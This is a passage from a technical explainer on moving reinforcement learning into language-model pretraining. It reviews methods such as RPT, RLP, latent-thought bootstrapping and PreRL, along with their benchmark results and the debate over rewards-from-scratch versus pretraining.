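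Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of readiness for reinforcement learning. It predicted final performance very well in chess, where every model learned from the same kind of games, and Chen and colleagues' coverage theorem gives a reason to expect this. But loss is an average over all the text, so raising the share of school problems from 0.1% to 1% could change it very little, even though that increase was enough for reinforcement learning to succeed. Two models with the same loss on different data may therefore respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning loop.

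Even with good measurements, the effect of reinforcement learning on a particular problem is hard to predict. In the hardest chess puzzles, the same training run made some rare correct moves more likely and also strengthened some wrong moves the model already favoured. Full-solution support would be low in both cases, and measuring individual steps doesn't show which moves the model will happen to sample and reinforce.

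## What happens when the loop is moved into pretraining?

In 2025, several groups applied reinforcement learning to ordinary text instead of problems with checkable answers. They had a model write out some reasoning before it predicted the next token. This tests how much iterated reasoning the model already does when it predicts a token directly. If it works through the necessary steps in its activations, writing them out first should add little.

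A gain could have causes other than the loop itself, though. Written reasoning takes far more compute per token than ordinary prediction, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same total compute. Benchmarks also favour models that reason in writing before they answer, which a base model may not do reliably. Later training teaches this habit anyway, so the comparison should also check whether the gain remains after both models have had that training.

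The approach goes back to Quiet-STaR (2024), which extended STaR, a method that needed problems with known answers, to arbitrary text. The model writes short thoughts throughout the text, and training reinforces those that help it predict what comes next.

### Rewarding a correct guess

Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), a method from Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), turns next-token prediction into a task with a verifiable reward. The software picks a position in a text and hides everything after it. The model makes eight attempts, each with some reasoning and a guess at what comes next. A guess earns 1 if it exactly matches the start of the hidden text and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the model as it would for a mathematics problem.

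One of their examples begins "Electric force grows with charge", and the next word is "size". A guess of "size" gets a reward of 1, but "magnitude" gets 0 even though it means the same thing.

Dong and colleagues used RPT to train a 14-billion-weight model on solutions to about 4,400 competition problems, skipping tokens that a small model found easy to predict. They tested the model before and after training on tokens about which it had initially been at least moderately uncertain. Before training, it predicted 41.6% of these correctly without reasoning, but only 3.3% when it had to reason first. After RPT, its accuracy with reasoning rose to 45.1%.

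The fall to 3.3% shows that a model that reasons well about problems can't automatically use reasoning to predict how someone else's text continues. The increase from 41.6% to 45.1% better measures what written reasoning adds, and it is small for so much extra computation, even on tokens chosen because they were hard to predict.

RPT also improved problem solving, raising the score on 200 test questions from 51.2% to 56.3%, while ordinary prediction on the same text lowered it to 10.7%. After reinforcement learning on similar questions, the RPT model scored 58.3%, the untouched model 52.7% and the model trained by ordinary prediction 13.0%. That last model is a poor baseline because it had the same text but not the same compute, and imitating short human solutions may have stopped it from reasoning at length. Compared with the untouched model, the RPT model answered about ten more of the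 200 questions correctly.

The starting model had also learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore can't show what RPT would do for a model that has only been pretrained.

### Rewarding a useful thought

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, addressed both problems. They started from base models and replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a measure of how much a thought helps. The model reads the text $x_{<t}$ before position $t$ and writes a thought $c$ without seeing what comes next. The reward is

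$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives the true next token $x_t$ after the thought. The baseline $\bar{p}$ is the token's probability without a thought, computed with a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights. The average reward for a thought is therefore how much it lowers the next-token loss below that baseline, so RLP has the same goal as pretraining.

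For each position, the model writes a group of $G$ thoughts. Advantages are relative to the group's mean, as in GRPO, but RLP multiplies the difference by $G/(G-1)$ instead of dividing it by the standard deviation. Suppose the text is "C=1+2, B=2+C, so B=" and the baseline gives the true token, 5, a probability of 20%. Four thoughts might then score as follows:

| Thought | Probability of 5 | Reward | Advantage |
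|---|---|---|---|
| "C is 3, so I need 2+3" | 50% | +0.92 | +1.07 |
| "I should find C first" | 25% | +0.22 | +0.15 |
| "These are equations" | 20% | 0 | -0.15 |
| "C is 2, so I need 2+2" | 10% | -0.69 | -1.07 |

The update makes the first two thoughts more likely and the last two less likely. It changes the weights only through the thought tokens and includes no ordinary prediction loss. Under RPT, a guess made after the first thought would be right about half the time, so showing that this thought is better than the second would take many attempts. RLP computes the difference directly from the probabilities.

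To save compute, the researchers applied the reward at only one random position per document, with 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. They compared RLP with ordinary prediction on a dataset rich in reasoning. The scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Further training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Text used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.2% |
| Ordinary prediction, same text | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
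| Ordinary prediction, same compute | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

Training on ordinary prediction with the same compute achieved about 40% of RLP's improvement, even though it used 35 times as much text. The remaining 5.3 points are good evidence that the method itself helps. RLP also worked on plain web pages, where it reached 42.1%. But the thoughts have to be long enough, because with a limit of 64 tokens the average was only 11.5%, far below the original model's.

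The most striking result is for Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, which has 12 billion weights. Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and applied RLP to 250 million more. Its average score was 61.3%, compared with 42.8% for the same model after 20 trillion tokens of ordinary training. The baseline had more data and more compute. It trained on about 200 billion extra tokens, whereas the compute used for RLP would cover ordinary training on only about 9 billion, if RLP uses 35 times as much compute per token here too.

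Much of this gain probably came from learning to reason before answering. The score on MMLU, a broad test that relies heavily on knowledge, rose from 54% to 79%, and 250 million tokens are unlikely to have taught the model that many facts. After both versions went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 (averages of 68.1% and 65.3%). A similar comparison with the 1.7-billion-weight model left a gap of 2.6 points.

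So RLP adds something that prediction did not, but the usual later training also adds most of it. The remaining advantage might be valuable if it persists in larger models with more extensive later training.

### Recovering the thinking behind a text

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat all written text as the compressed result of a longer process of thinking. A mathematics paper, for example, may take months of work and contain only a few pages of argument. A reader who works out the missing steps learns more than one who only reads the words. They suggest that a model could learn more from the same text if its training data included those steps.

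They first had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, write the missing thoughts for 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. Unlike the thoughts in RLP, these came from a model that could see the passage they were meant to explain. The researchers placed each thought next to its passage, between special markers, and continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, by ordinary next-token prediction. Every model in the comparison trained on 8 billion tokens in total, including repeats:

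| Training text | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7% |
| 8 billion tokens of new text, without repeats | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% |
| The original text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts | 25.4% |

The jump from 5.7% to 25.4% therefore depends on a stronger teacher, and the 8-billion-token budget doesn't include the teacher's compute. Paraphrases from the same teacher account for about 70% of the jump. The other 6 points suggest that linking each thought to the passage it explains helps. When the researchers instead mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, the score was 22.4%.

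The teacher played a much smaller part in their next experiment. TinyLlama learned from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts on 240 million tokens, then wrote its own for a separate 1.9 billion. For each passage $X$, it wrote four candidate thoughts $Z$. The software gave each one the weight

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

and picked one at random in proportion to these weights. The weight is high if the thought is plausible before the passage appears, $p(Z)$, and makes the passage likely, $p(X \mid Z)$. A thought that simply copied the passage would do very well on $p(X \mid Z)$ but badly on $p(Z)$. Dividing by $q(Z \mid X)$, the probability of writing the thought after seeing the passage, corrects for the model's tendency to produce some thoughts more often than others.

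The researchers then trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the text with the chosen thoughts, and the resulting model wrote the thoughts for the next round. MATH scores rose for three rounds, or for four when they fine-tuned each model on MATH problems before testing. The models beat one trained for the same number of tokens on the original text alone, though this comparison also leaves out the compute used to write the thoughts.

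Ruan and colleagues isolated the effect of closing the loop by using new text in every round and varying which model wrote the thoughts. In some runs the latest model wrote them, and in others an earlier model continued to write them. The runs with the latest model did better, and their lead grew in later rounds. A model that had learned from better thoughts could write better ones, just as AlphaGo Zero's games improved along with its network.

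This loop updates the weights using only next-token prediction and has no answer checker. It selects thoughts that make real passages of text more likely. The experiment used one small model and mostly mathematical text. Over the rounds, the model got worse at grade-school problems when given a few examples in its prompt, but not after fine-tuning.

### Other judges and other places to reason

The true continuation of a web page isn't always worth imitating. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) propose Self-Improving Pretraining, in which a stronger model sets the target. The stronger model can rewrite the next 128 tokens of a document, and judges the rewrite, the original and attempts by the model being trained. Early in training it mostly picks the original or the rewrite, and later it picks the trained model's attempts more often. A version aimed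 at factual accuracy raised a 1.4-billion-weight model's average on factuality tests from 42.3% to 57.6%, compared with 44.0% after further ordinary pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that the method is slower, but argue that it will be worthwhile when new text is scarcer than compute.

The same paper inserts a larger model's thoughts into mid-training text for Llama 3 8B. After the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the average score was 16% with plain mid-training text and 35% with the thoughts. Adding a stage that rewarded the model's own thoughts brought it to 38%, so most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model. On Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model, the full method barely improved on the original, possibly because Qwen's earlier training had already included much of what the thoughts provide.

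Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, introduce PreRL, which samples answers to mathematics questions as usual but removes the question before calculating the update. Training therefore changes how likely the reasoning is in general. The update resembles pretraining in form but uses no pretraining corpus. Reinforcing correct answers this way eventually made the model worse, while penalising wrong ones quickly made it reflect more. Penalising wrong answers for a short period and then switching to ordinary GRPO gave Qwen3-4B an average score of 57.5%, compared with 55.8% for GRPO alone and 57.0% for the best GRPO variant tested.

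A looped model can reason before each prediction by running its layers again instead of writing out steps. In *LoopRPT* (2026), Tang, Jiang and colleagues reward each pass through the layers. The reward is larger if the pass makes the true token likelier than a slowly updated copy of the model does, and smaller if it comes later than the pass at which that copy would stop. In the 2.6-billion-weight Ouro model, accuracy on the hardest tokens rose from 34.4% to 37.2% while the average number of passes fell from 3.5 to 2.3, which suggests that the reward made each pass more useful. The accuracy gain is close to what Dong and colleagues achieved with long written reasoning.

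### The case for rewards from the start

These methods all keep some form of prediction, but Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* that a model should learn to reason through rewards before it learns from human text. Most text gives the results of reasoning without the steps. A model that reads "5+3=8" many times can learn that a number follows the equals sign without learning to add. They also argue that pretraining may give a model habits that later reinforcement learning can't undo, and point out that AlphaZero, which learned from scratch, surpassed the version of AlphaGo that began with human games.

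AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in several ways, so the conference version of the paper, *Position* (2025), reports a controlled comparison in Go on a small 9×9 board. A program trained only by reinforcement learning won 66% of its games against one trained first to imitate leading players and then by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When the opponent's penalty was five times as strong, the program trained only by reinforcement learning won 92%.

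The case against pretraining is weaker because it depends on the penalty. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both programs could reach the same optimal play. They reply that language models generally need it because they otherwise learn to produce gibberish that scores well. But Dong and colleagues trained without a penalty, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues got slightly better results without one. Those runs were short and still used clipping, so models may still learn to produce gibberish in longer training.

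The greater obstacle is the number of attempts needed. A language model chooses among about 40,000 tokens at each step, so one with random weights would produce a particular five-token answer about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. Until it succeeds, it learns nothing from a reward for correct answers, whereas a model trained on ordinary prediction learns from the first token. Han and colleagues consider reinforcement learning from scratch on natural language infeasible for this reason. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols and gradually enlarging the vocabulary. The Go experiment doesn't test whether reasoning learned that way would transfer to language.

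Self-Improving Pretraining included runs from random weights, but the new model could learn from a larger model's rewrites before its own attempts were any good. This avoids the inefficiency of random search by relying on imitation again.

### When solutions join the corpus

A loop can also pass through pretraining without changing how any model is trained. A reasoning model attempts many problems, and the developer keeps the attempts that reach the right answer. Software removes the dead ends and adds the cleaned solutions to the next model's pretraining corpus. That model learns to predict them like any other text, then solves harder problems. Its solutions can go into the corpus for the model after it.

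In a January 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that much of the point of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was "to generate training data for the next model", and that every problem it solved could help train o3. Gwern was inferring OpenAI's strategy from outside the company.

Pretraining is still an open loop for each model, but the loop closes over several generations as models train on text written by earlier ones. That text also carries the results of reinforcement learning from one model to another, which makes it harder to interpret comparisons between base models and models trained with reinforcement learning. If a recent base model checks its work or solves a problem on the fiftieth attempt, it may have learned this from solutions that an earlier model found through reinforcement learning. The comparison would then underestimate what reinforcement learning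 had contributed.

Published work shows that developers can train on model-written text at a large scale. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* used about 10 billion tokens of mid-training data, including the larger model's thoughts, and Ruan and colleagues cite several small models pretrained on synthetic textbooks and exercises. We can't tell from these examples what share of a leading commercial model's corpus comes from other models, or how much of that share consists of solutions found through reinforcement learning.

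The benefit depends on how developers select the text. In one experiment in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, a model that trained on its own continuations, with no judge to choose among them, collapsed into meaningless strings of words. Checking only final answers is a weak filter too, because it lets through the kind of faulty reasoning that Wen and colleagues found behind correct answers. A model pretrained on such reasoning will learn to predict its faults. Removing dead ends could also do harm, because they contain the backtracking that helped Gandhi and colleagues' models improve during reinforcement learning.
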